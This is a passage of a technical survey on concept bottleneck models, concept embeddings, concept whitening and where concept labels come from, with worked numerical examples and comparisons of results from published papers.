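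How much the corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. With all 10 concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, although it was slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its label predictor had learned from true concept labels, which are what an intervention supplies. A sequential or joint label predictor instead adapts to the detectors' systematic errors. For example, if a detector usually returns 1.5 for knees whose true value is 2, the label predictor learns to treat 1.5 as severe, and a corrected value of 2 may then push the grade too high.

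A joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate when Koh and colleagues corrected its concepts. The concept loss had too little weight to keep the model's scores close to the concepts, so the true values were no longer the right inputs for its label predictor. They also found that corrections worked less well with a linear label predictor than with a three-layer one, even when both had similar accuracy beforehand, and could not explain why. High task and concept accuracy therefore doesn't show that correcting a model's concepts will improve its predictions.

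For yes-or-no concepts in the sequential and joint bird models, f receives the number z before the sigmoid turns it into a probability σ(z). *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the same construction, in which an intervention changes z. Setting z to 1 for "present" would be wrong, since σ(1) is only 0.73. Koh and colleagues instead set z to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". When they trained a joint model that passes probabilities to f, it responded better to interventions, but its task error before any intervention was 0.224 instead of 0.199.

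### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

A standard classifier may learn to recognise a species by where it usually appears. To test whether a bottleneck reduces this, Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset by cutting each bird out of its CUB photograph and pasting it onto a picture of a place. During training, each species had its own kind of place, such as a forest path for one species of cuckoo. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so that species might appear in a coffee shop.

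The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to several species sharing each concept. Birds with black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, so the background doesn't reliably predict black wings, even though it perfectly predicts the species.

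The bottleneck models still misclassified almost half the birds, and their concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% on the ordinary CUB images. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. A concept that occurred in only one species would be as closely tied to the background as the species itself.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

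Experts' time is limited, and a CUB model has 112 concepts that they could check. Koh and colleagues asked about bird concepts in random order, and used a fixed order for the x-rays. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose separately for each image. Their method, CooP, gives every unchecked concept a value

α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

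The method queries the concept with the highest value, recomputes the prediction with the answer, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept score, which is highest when the detector assigns equal probability to presence and absence. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted class. The weights α, β and γ are tuned on validation images.

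The influence formula averages the possible outcomes before measuring the change, so it can miss concepts that matter. Suppose the model gives "crow" a probability of 0.6, and a concept that is equally likely to be present or absent would raise this to 0.8 if present and lower it to 0.4 if absent. The average is still 0.6, so the influence is zero, even though either answer would shift the prediction by 0.2. The uncertainty term partly compensates for this.

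On birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays, CooP improved predictions faster than any fixed order. The size of the gain from five questions is unclear because the paper reports 5–10% in its abstract and 20–25% in its results section. Chauhan and colleagues simulated the answers from dataset labels too. In one of their examples, a bird's wings are closed, and CooP selects the question about wing shape because the model can't infer it from the photograph. The dataset's species-level labels supply an answer, but a person looking at the same photograph might not be able to give one.

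*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for choosing which concepts an expert should check first. The simplest rule ranks concepts by 1/|s − 0.5|, where s is the concept score as a probability. A concept with a score of 0.55 gets a value of 20 and one with a score of 0.9 gets 2.5, so the expert checks the 0.55 concept first. On CUB, halving the task error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with this rule. The advantage shrank when one question covered a whole group of related concepts, such as all wing colours. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the rule.

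Another of their rules sets each concept to absent and then to present, recomputing the prediction each time. It averages the sizes of the two changes, weighted by the probability of each value, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel out. For 112 concepts this takes 226 passes through the label predictor, which usually costs far less than an expert's time. The rule was the best practical one on SkinCon, a dataset of skin images with concept labels from dermatologists, though its lead over random order was smaller there.

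Experiments on SkinCon also showed the limits of interventions. Correcting every concept reduced the task error to zero on CUB, but left it at around 29% on SkinCon. The error reached zero on CUB partly because the concept labels are assigned by species, so a full set of them can identify the species. In sequential and joint models, correcting SkinCon concepts raised the error. Shin and colleagues suspect that the available concepts don't cover everything the diagnosis requires. When they hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data and corrected all the rest, about 13% of predictions were still wrong.

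Shin and colleagues also identified two mistakes in common practice, one of which is setting a concept to "absent" when the relevant body part is not visible. Koh and colleagues describe doing this on CUB in an appendix to their paper. But a black tern has black wings even if the photograph hides them. When Shin and colleagues applied this practice to images whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly, the task error rose to more than seven times its original level.

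The other mistake is to give every bird of a species the labels most common for that species. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained on majority labels may recognise a white-bellied tern only if it wrongly predicts black underparts. If an expert corrects that prediction to white, the model may then misclassify a bird it had classified correctly.

### Concept embedding models

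A single number per concept leaves little room for anything the concept list omits. One remedy is to add neurons without concept labels to the bottleneck, but the label predictor can then rely on them and ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, instead represent each concept by a list of numbers, called an embedding. For every image, the network computes one embedding e⁺ for the case that the concept is present and another, e⁻, for the case that it is absent. It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and passes the label predictor the mixture

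e = p·e⁺ + (1 − p)·e⁻

Suppose e⁺ is (1.0, 0.2), e⁻ is (−0.5, 0.4) and p is 0.1. The label predictor then receives (−0.35, 0.38). If an expert says the concept is present, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (1.0, 0.2). To prepare the model for such changes, training randomly replaces each p with its concept's true label a quarter of the time.

The table compares task accuracies from the same paper. The ordinary bottleneck was trained jointly and passes on probabilities. The hybrid has extra neurons without concept labels.

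| Model | CUB | CelebA | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 73.4% | 26.8% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 73.0% | 25.1% | 51.4% |
| Hybrid | 70.7% | 30.2% | 99.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 77.1% | 30.6% | 99.2% |

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and its 256 classes are the combinations of eight attributes. The models had concept labels for only six of these. Even perfect scores for those six would leave four possible classes, so a model has to get information about the other two attributes elsewhere. In the XOR task, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear label predictor can compute this from two numbers, for the same reason that no line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows in the earlier example. A more flexible label predictor could solve the task from two ordinary scores, so the large gain on XOR reflects the limits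 of the linear label predictor as much as it reflects the bottleneck.

The CUB accuracies are lower than the roughly 80% that Koh and colleagues' joint model reached, but the two papers used different base networks, so the fair comparison is within the table. There, concept embeddings beat the network without concept labels by almost four percentage points.

Correcting concepts improved the embedding model's predictions but hardly changed the hybrid's. On CUB, where the concepts describe the species almost completely, independently trained ordinary bottlenecks tended to gain more from correct interventions than the embedding model did. On CelebA, the embedding model gained much more.

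It also lost less accuracy than ordinary bottlenecks after a few wrong interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count this as an advantage because experts make mistakes. They suggest that the wrong embedding still carries useful information about the task, which is possible because the network computes both embeddings from the image. Even a concept an expert sets by hand therefore carries extra information, which is a form of leakage.

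This resilience can also be a sign that a model bypasses its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that such a model should react less when someone corrects or corrupts its concepts. With concepts set to wrong values, the paper's model, LDCBM, lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model, which the paper takes as evidence that LDCBM's predictions depend more on the concepts. A user who wants protection from occasional mistakes might prefer the embedding model, but its stability makes it harder to tell how much its predictions depend on the concepts.

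### Converting a trained network

All these models need concept labels on the images that they learn the task from. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove this requirement by adding a bottleneck to a trained network. They freeze the network and use its activations a just before the final classification. For each concept, they fit a CAV v with a linear support vector machine, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. The images can come from another dataset, such as Broden. The concept score is

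score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

For example, if a = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), the score is 4/2 = 2. The score measures how far the activations extend along the CAV and is not a probability. A linear label predictor then learns the task from the scores, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero so that people can read the rest.

An analyst can also edit these weights, for example by zeroing the weight of an irrelevant concept that a skin lesion classifier relies on. This edit changes the prediction for every image, whereas an intervention changes it for only one.

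In such a model, g consists of the frozen network and the CAVs, so the concepts can contribute only what the layer already encodes. Where the list of concepts is too short, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual path, a second linear predictor r that receives the activations directly:

ŷ = f(scores) + r(a)

Training fits f first and keeps it fixed while fitting r, so r learns to correct f's errors. The table shows the resulting accuracies.

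| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88.8% | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| Concepts only | 77.7% | 52.0% | 58.8% |
| Concepts and residual path | 87.1% | 68.0% | 61.0% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. On CUB, 112 bird concepts were almost enough to preserve accuracy, but with 170 general concepts on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Replacing the CAVs with vectors that a vision-language model computed from concept names recovered 8 of those points.

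For two datasets of skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On the first dataset, this probability fell from 0.963 for the original network to 0.947 for a bottleneck with only eight concepts. On the second, it fell from 0.821 to 0.736. They describe both results as matching the original network, which is reasonable for the first dataset but overstates the result on the second.

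The residual path restores accuracy by letting information reach the answer without passing through the concepts. Suppose the concept scores give "rose" 2.0 points and "tulip" 1.0, and the residual path adds −0.5 and 1.0. The totals are then 1.5 for "rose" and 2.0 for "tulip", so the model answers "tulip" although the concepts favour "rose". On CIFAR-100, adding this path raises accuracy from 52% to 68%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it mostly corrected wrong answers and did not change confident ones, but they acknowledge that it may dominate the prediction when the concepts are insufficient.

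Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a side path prevents clean interventions, because it may carry information about the concept an expert is trying to change. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a variant that gives one predictor both the concept scores and the activations, and notes the same trade-off between task performance and faithfulness to the bottleneck. Researchers are still developing the idea, as in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Another approach is to choose concepts that suit the network better. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts candidate concepts from the network's activations and has multimodal language models name and score them.

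### What task accuracy leaves open

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) question whether accuracy is a useful measure of post-hoc bottlenecks. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, they replaced the learned concept vectors with random ones. The models could still reach competitive task accuracy, even though the resulting scores had no meaning.

An example with two activations shows how this is possible. Let the meaningless scores be s₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and s₂ = 3a₁ − a₂. The label predictor can recover the activations exactly, since a₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and a₂ = (3s₁ − s₂)/7, and then give the same answer as the original network without using any concept. Layers have far more activations, but these tend to vary in far fewer independent ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, if the activations lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace and the final classifier is linear,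 as few as m random scores can reproduce the original answers.

High task accuracy therefore doesn't show that a post-hoc model's concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. Accuracy can also be low when the detectors are good, because the list of concepts can be too short for the task, as on CIFAR-100. The scores need to be tested separately against concept labels, preferably on images from the task.

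Where such labels don't exist, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose an indirect check for detectors trained on another dataset. They train a simple classifier to tell the concept images from the task images. If it succeeds easily, the network represents the two sets differently, and a "yellow" detector trained on photographs of rooms and streets may not work on birds.

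## How can a hidden layer be aligned with concepts without a bottleneck?

A bottleneck makes the task prediction depend only on the listed concepts, which reduces accuracy when the list is incomplete. Two other designs use concept labels in training but leave the network's layers at full width. Concept whitening gives each concept its own axis inside a hidden layer, and later layers receive these axes along with all the others. An auxiliary concept output constrains the hidden layer more loosely, using a side branch to predict concepts from it while the rest of the network predicts the task as usual.

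### Whitening and rotating a layer

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and scale each filter's output to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces one of these layers with a module that also removes the correlations between filters and then rotates the axes towards chosen concepts.

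Let z be the list of d activations, one per filter, μ their average over the training images, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each filter varies and how each pair varies together. The whitening step computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Afterwards, every axis has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and no two axes are correlated. Many different matrices W achieve this. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) notes that there are infinitely many, since whitened data remain white after any rotation. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to choose a rotation that suits the concepts. They collect n_j example images for each of k concepts and look for axes q₁, …, q_k that maximise

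Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ qⱼᵀψ(zᵢⱼ), subject to QᵀQ = I

where zᵢⱼ is the list of activations for the i-th example of concept j, and Q is the matrix whose columns are all d axes. The sum is largest when each concept's examples have high values on that concept's axis. The constraint fixes every axis at length 1 and keeps the axes perpendicular, so two concepts can't share a direction. The module then passes Qᵀψ(z) to the next layer, and the j-th number in this list is the score for concept j.

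A layer with two filters shows why both steps are necessary. Let s be the amount of stripes in a photograph and g the amount of grass, both measured from their averages. Suppose they vary independently with a variance of 1, and the filters compute

a₁ = 2s + g and a₂ = s + 2g

The two filters' activations have a correlation of 0.8, and each filter mixes the two concepts. A value of 2 on the first filter could mean one unit of extra stripes or two of extra grass. One way to whiten these activations is to divide the sum a₁ + a₂ and the difference a₂ − a₁ by their standard deviations, 3√2 and √2. The table gives the values for one photograph with a unit of extra stripes and another with a unit of extra grass.

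| | Extra stripes | Extra grass |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| After whitening | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| After rotation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The original directions for stripes and grass are only about 37° apart, although the concepts are unrelated. Whitening makes them perpendicular, but the first axis still responds equally to both. The rotation then gives each concept its own axis. Rotation alone would have kept the directions 37° apart, so they couldn't have lined up with two perpendicular axes. Batch normalisation would have divided both filters by √5 and left their correlation at 0.8.

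Training alternates between the task and the concepts. For 20 batches, the network learns the task as usual while Q stays fixed. Then Chen and colleagues hold everything else fixed and update Q with a batch of examples for each concept. An ordinary gradient step would leave the axes no longer perpendicular, so they use the Cayley transform, which turns the step into a rotation:

Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

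Here G is the gradient of the negative of the rotation objective, and η is the step size.

The concept labels therefore directly influence only Q. The earlier layers adapt to the rotated axes only through the task loss, whereas a bottleneck model's concept loss would also train them to detect airplanes. The concept examples can come from another dataset, so the task images need no concept labels.

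### What the whitened axes show

Chen and colleagues tested the module on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For concept examples, they cropped objects from MS COCO, a dataset with labelled boxes around 80 kinds of object. They replaced one batch normalisation layer in trained networks with the module, then trained for one more pass over the data. The table shows the share of scenes classified correctly, averaged over different positions of the module and over runs that each used three randomly chosen concepts.

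| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The module barely affected accuracy, and going from three to nine concepts lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This is less surprising than it would be for a bottleneck, because the module keeps all d axes (512 in a late layer of ResNet-18). Whitening and rotation are also reversible, so the module loses no information.

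To measure how well the layer separated seven concepts, the researchers divided the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. A ratio near 1 means that the concepts point in almost the same direction. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.35 with whitening. Adding a loss that trained individual axes to classify the concepts, without whitening, only reduced it to 0.85. A layer can allow accurate classification of concepts while their directions remain close together. But whitening directly imposes the geometry that the ratio measures, so a low ratio is only weak evidence that each axis responds to the right concept.

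A more direct measure is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Across 14 concepts and eight layers, the whitened axes mostly had a higher AUC than CAVs and the best single filters in ordinary networks. The comparison may be unfair to the CAVs, because Chen and colleagues trained them to separate cropped objects from whole scenes but tested them on separating one kind of cropped object from the 79 others. A CAV that had partly learned to recognise cropped images would do badly on that test.

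The axes became much more accurate in later layers, as the AUC values for ResNet-18 show.

| Concept | Layer 2 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

In layer 16, the ten images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis all matched the concept. In layer 2, they mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis picked out warm colours. A photograph of a blue bed therefore ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in the early layers, and the order reversed in deeper ones. Chen and colleagues regard these simpler features as discoveries about how the network builds up a concept. The feature an axis picks out also depends on how they turn its grid of values into one score. For "person" in layer 2, averaging the whole grid gave images with dense texture, while averaging the maxima of small regions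 gave dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. An early axis is therefore better described by the images that activate it than by its concept's name.

Later layers receive the whitened axes, so a researcher can also test whether the prediction depends on them. Chen and colleagues shuffled one axis's values between test images and divided the new loss by the original one. The "airplane" axis mattered much more for recognising airfields than for recognising bedrooms. On skin lesions, the axis for "patient under 20" had a ratio of about 1, meaning no effect, and the axis for lesions of at least 10 mm mattered more than most. The most important axis had no assigned concept and was activated mostly by the borders of lesions. Because the layer keeps its full width, the network can rely mainly on axes that nobody has named. Even when a concept's ratio is near 1, the network may still use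 that concept, because uncorrelated axes can share information through nonlinear relationships.

### Concepts that occur together

Whitening separated stripes from grass in the example because the two varied independently. If most striped animals in the task images stand in grass, the concepts are correlated, but the module still forces their axes to be uncorrelated. At least one axis then cannot match its concept exactly, even if the layer encodes both concepts perfectly.

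Correlations behave like the cosines of angles, so we can calculate the size of this error. Suppose the true amounts of stripes and grass have a correlation of 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of 37°. Their axes must be 90° apart, so the two axes together must deviate from their concepts by at least 53°. If they deviate equally, each axis has a correlation of at most 0.89 with its own concept, and at that maximum it also has a correlation of 0.45 with the other concept. If the first axis matches stripes perfectly, the second can reach a correlation of only 0.6 with grass. Its score is then (g − 0.8s)/0.6, so adding stripes to a photograph lowers its "grass" score even when the amount of grass stays the same.

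Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving "airplane" and "sky" as an example. They suggest grouping the axes by topic and removing correlations only between groups.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, adapt concept whitening to concepts that are related by definition. They trained on 21 kinds of agricultural object, including the apple varieties Melrose and Fuji. With ordinary concept whitening, nearly all images had high values on the Melrose axis and low values on the Fuji axis. Their version changes the rotation objective so that images of a general concept, such as "apple", also have high values on the axes of its subtypes. A further loss keeps related classes closer together than unrelated ones. The evidence for better separation is mostly visual, from plots of the activations that show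 clearer groups. Task accuracy was about 69% with either method and varied by more than three points between runs. The original method doesn't always fail on similar concepts, since Chen and colleagues found that it could distinguish "bus" from "car".

Whitening has since been used beyond image classifiers. In *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network that classifies how the layers of a crystal are stacked. The network was 84.9% accurate with whitening and 85.6% with batch normalisation, which is consistent with the small effect on scene recognition. In a second network, which predicted magnetism, they aligned the layer with nine physical quantities. R² was about 0.6 for the numbers of certain electrons and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the best-aligned magnetic interactions.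 They describe R² as measuring how strongly any dimension of the layer follows a quantity, so these values don't establish that the axis assigned to a quantity follows it.

Other researchers apply similar ideas to networks that are already trained. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) presents a method for making correlated concept directions perpendicular. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) whitens CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without retraining it. The resulting axes corresponded roughly to animals, vehicles, plants and food, though some remained partly mixed. People named these axes afterwards, whereas concept whitening uses labelled examples to decide in advance what an axis should represent.

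### An extra output for concepts

An auxiliary concept output puts no constraint on the axes. Let h(x) be the activations of a hidden layer, f the rest of the network, and u a small branch that predicts concepts:

ŷ = f(h(x)) and ĉ = u(h(x))

Training minimises the task loss plus a weighted concept loss, L_Y(ŷ, y) + λL_C(ĉ, c), as in a joint bottleneck model, but f receives the whole hidden layer h instead of the concept scores. The concept loss can still improve the task prediction because it changes h.

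Koh and colleagues included such a multitask model as a baseline, applying the concept loss to the last hidden layer. On the CUB birds, its task error was 0.162, lower than the standard network's 0.175 and the joint bottleneck's 0.199. On the knee x-rays, its RMSE was 0.425, between the standard network's 0.441 and the joint bottleneck's 0.418, but its difference from the bottleneck was within the variation between training runs. The bird result suggests that the bottleneck is less accurate because it restricts what the label predictor receives, since training with the same concept labels improved accuracy without that restriction.

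The depth of the branch may matter too. Li, Zia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, attach outputs for simpler concepts to earlier layers and the task output to the end. They illustrate the benefit with a network that has one hidden value:

y = max(0, w₂ · max(0, w₁x + b₁) + b₂)

Suppose the correct weights and constants are w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1, b₁ = −2 and b₂ = −7, and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, for which the output is always 0. A network with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = −10 fits these examples perfectly but returns 0 instead of 3 for x = 4. Labels for the hidden value would expose the mistake, because it should be 1, 4 and 7 on the training inputs, and the wrong network computes 0, 1 and 2. (The paper prints other hidden labels, which don't follow from its own formula, but the argument is the same.)

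Li and colleagues also argue that a concept output is guaranteed to help only if it comes before the task output. If the task label determines the concept, as "cup" determines "container", any layer that supports the right task label also supports the right concept, so adding a concept output at that layer doesn't rule out any wrong solutions. They tested this with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups.

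| Labels used in training | Error on the 100 classes |
|---|---|
| Classes only | 23.31% |
| Classes and groups, both at the last layer | 23.26% |
| Classes at the last layer, groups at layer 16 | 22.46% |
| The same, with random group labels | 27.53% |

The earlier output reduced the error by 0.85 percentage points, while the output at the last layer made almost no difference. The results with random labels show that the content of the concept labels matters. But the multitask result on CUB complicates the argument, because training the last hidden layer to predict the processed bird attributes reduced the task error even though those attributes follow from the species. Li and colleagues assume a network that can represent any function and a training process equally likely to find any solution that fits the data. Real training may not meet these conditions, so extra labels at the last layer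 may help even when the theory guarantees no benefit.

### Why editing the extra output changes nothing

A model with an auxiliary output computes the concept score in a side branch and, unlike a bottleneck model, does not use that score to compute the task prediction. Suppose the hidden layer for a knee x-ray is h = (2, 1), the concept branch computes a bone-spur score of h₁ − h₂ = 1, and the task branch computes a severity grade of 0.5h₁ + h₂ = 2. If a radiologist sees no spur and changes the score to 0, the grade stays at 2 because h is still (2, 1).

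To change the grade, someone would have to edit the hidden layer, and the concept score doesn't determine how. The hidden-layer activations (1, 1) and (2, 2) both give a bone-spur score of 0, but the grade is 1.5 for the first and 3 for the second. Koh and colleagues describe the same difficulty for probes, where it is unclear how to edit the activations to change only one concept.

Training with the concept branch can change the network's task predictions, but removing the branch after training does not affect them. Accurate output from the branch is therefore evidence that the hidden layer encodes a concept, but not that the task prediction uses it.

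## Where do concept labels come from, and how many are needed?

A concept bottleneck model normally needs a label for every concept in every training image. For 10,000 images and 50 concepts, that means 500,000 yes-or-no judgements in addition to the task labels. At five seconds each, these judgements would take almost 700 hours. The original annotations of the CUB bird dataset cover 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels.

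A probe needs far fewer labelled images because it needs examples only of the concept under study. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images for some concepts, and at that rate 50 concepts would take 1,500 images. The counterexamples can be random unlabelled photographs, provided that few of them show the concept. For "striped", any random photograph that contains stripes is a wrong counterexample.

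### When there are too few examples

Net2Vec, which learns a weight for every filter in a layer, failed mostly on concepts with few training examples. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Fong and Vedaldi found 133 concepts for which the learned combination was no better than a single filter at detecting whether the concept was present. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, and all but one had fewer than 100. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures to overfitting. With 256 weights and only 20 positive images, a detector can fit patterns that occur in those images by chance. A single-filter detector is less prone to this because it has only one weight and a constant.

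These counts don't show how often a small sample leads to failure, because they leave out the concepts that had few examples and still worked. The choice of images matters too. Thirty clear close-ups of stripes are probably easier to learn from than 30 street scenes in which something striped fills a small corner. One check is to train the detector on 20, 40 and 80 examples and compare its accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy is still rising at 80, more labels would probably help.

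Testing also requires labels. A true-positive rate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points when measured on 10 striped images, and 4 points on 100. For a rare concept, finding enough positive test images may take more work than finding the training images.

A model that needs fewer images can still need more labels. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck matched the standard network on knee x-rays with about 25% of the 21,340 training images, or about 5,300. Each image was labeled with ten concepts and a severity grade, so the bottleneck used almost 59,000 labels, nearly three times the standard network's 21,340.

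Koh and colleagues argue that this exchange is worthwhile when a new training example would require an invasive procedure, since a doctor already looking at an image can record a few more findings with little extra effort.

### Labels for a class and labels for an image

Each of the original CUB labels came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds. Many attributes are hard to tell apart, so one worker might call a species' belly red and another might call it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote within each species to deal with this noise.

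Voting corrects most random mistakes. Suppose every bird of a species has black wings and each worker independently gets this wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong about 6% of the time with five photographs and about 0.4% of the time with 15. But voting can't correct a mistake that most workers share. If most of them call rufous bellies red, the vote gives every bird of the species the wrong label, including those that a minority had labelled correctly.

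Voting also erases real differences between birds of the same species, such as those Koh and colleagues mention between the sexes and between young and adult birds. If 60% of a species' photographs show black males and 40% show brown females, the vote labels all of them "black" and none of them "brown", so both labels are wrong for every female. A detector that correctly identifies a female as brown is marked wrong when researchers test it against these labels.

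Per-class labels take less work to collect than per-image labels. A table of 112 attributes for 200 species has 22,400 entries, and someone with a field guide could fill it in without looking at the photographs. Labelling the same attributes for every CUB photograph takes 1.3 million judgements.

Each knee x-ray is labeled, but some of the labels are assumptions. For most findings, radiologists examined only participants whose arthritis had reached grade 2 on the original scale of 0 to 4, in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, set the findings to zero for everyone else. The findings then couldn't distinguish most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1, so they merged the two grades. The labels also differ in reliability. Two radiologists read the severity grade and the joint space narrowing, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but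 only one read the other findings. When a detector disagrees with such a label, the label may be wrong.

### Letting the detector guide the labelling

In active learning, people label a few examples, train a detector on them, and use its output to decide what to label next. The standard rule is to choose the examples the detector is least sure about, such as those with scores near 0.5. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, let a person make the choice instead. Their system, ConceptExtract, works in a loop:

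1. The system cuts images into patches, runs them through the network under study and records their activations at one layer.
2. It arranges the patches on a screen so that similar ones are close together.
3. The user marks ten patches that contain the concept and ten that don't.
4. The system trains a small detector on altered copies of these patches (rotated, blurred or turned grey, for example) and gives every patch a score from 0 to 1.
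5. The user looks for confident mistakes, adds four positive and four negative patches, and starts the next round of training.

After three more rounds, the user has labelled 22 patches of each kind. Zhao and colleagues tested the loop on a network that finds lost cargo on roads, and used the dataset's detailed object labels to check the results. They measured precision, the share of selected patches that contain the concept. For an easy category called "standard objects", labelling about 3% of the data gave a precision of 80% among the 100 highest-scoring patches.

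With only eight labelled patches of each kind, the detectors beat a baseline that used 22 of each and followed the standard rule. It isn't clear how much of this advantage came from people choosing better patches, because they could also crop a patch to the part that showed the concept, which the baseline couldn't do. High precision among the top patches doesn't show how many other examples the detector missed.

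More labels can't produce a good detector for a concept that the layer doesn't encode. For "bobby cars", a kind of toy car, they hardly helped. A detector trained on all the labelled data still had a precision below 50% beyond the 50 highest-scoring patches. The road network had learned only to separate cargo, road and background, so distinguishing one kind of cargo from another was of little use for its task. When Zhao and colleagues instead used activations from VGG16, which had learned to classify a much wider range of objects, precision among the top 50 patches rose from about 40% to 70% for toy cars and from 50% to 90% for dogs.

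Semi-supervised extraction, used by a method called CME, also learns from unlabelled images. Suppose a layer has a single activation, which is 2 for an image labelled striped and 8 for one labelled unstriped. From these two labels alone, a natural boundary is the midpoint, 5. If the unlabelled images form one group between 1 and 3 and another between 4 and 9, a boundary at 3.5 fits the data better, and an image at 4.5 now counts as unstriped. This works only if the groups correspond to the concept. If they correspond to indoor and outdoor photographs instead, the unlabelled images move the boundary to the wrong place.

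### Labels from language and vision-language models

Other methods use no human concept labels at all. They rely on vision-language models, which have learned from large collections of images and text. One of them, VLG-CBM, builds a concept bottleneck model in five steps:

1. A language model lists features that might help to recognise each class, and a filter removes unsuitable suggestions.
2. Grounding DINO, a model that searches an image for whatever a text describes, looks for each feature in each training image. It returns a box around every match and a confidence value.
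3. The method discards matches with low confidence and turns the rest into concept labels.
4. It trains concept detectors on these labels. It can also train them on cut-outs of the boxes, so that they depend less on the background.
5. It trains a linear label predictor on the concept scores, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero.

Two other methods use CLIP, whose embeddings of an image and a matching text should point in similar directions. Label-free concept bottleneck models compute this similarity for every image and concept description, then train detectors to reproduce it. Language in a Bottle (LaBo) uses the similarities directly as concept scores, so CLIP has to run on every new image. Both methods train on degrees of similarity rather than judgements about whether a concept is present.

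The list of concepts can be flawed before any labelling begins. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) collected unsuitable concepts that had passed these methods' filters on the bird dataset. Label-free models kept "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a loud, harsh cry", and VLG-CBM kept "a trackpad or mouse". A photograph can't show a cry, so a score for that concept must measure something else.

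### Agreement between machine and expert labels

To test the labels separately from the concept lists, Debole and colleagues gave the models concepts that people had already labelled and compared the models' labels with the human ones. They used three datasets, Shapes3D (computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with concepts such as "red floor"), CelebA (faces) and CUB (birds). The table gives precision followed by recall, both averaged over the concepts. Recall is the share of the human "present" labels that the model also gave.

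| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

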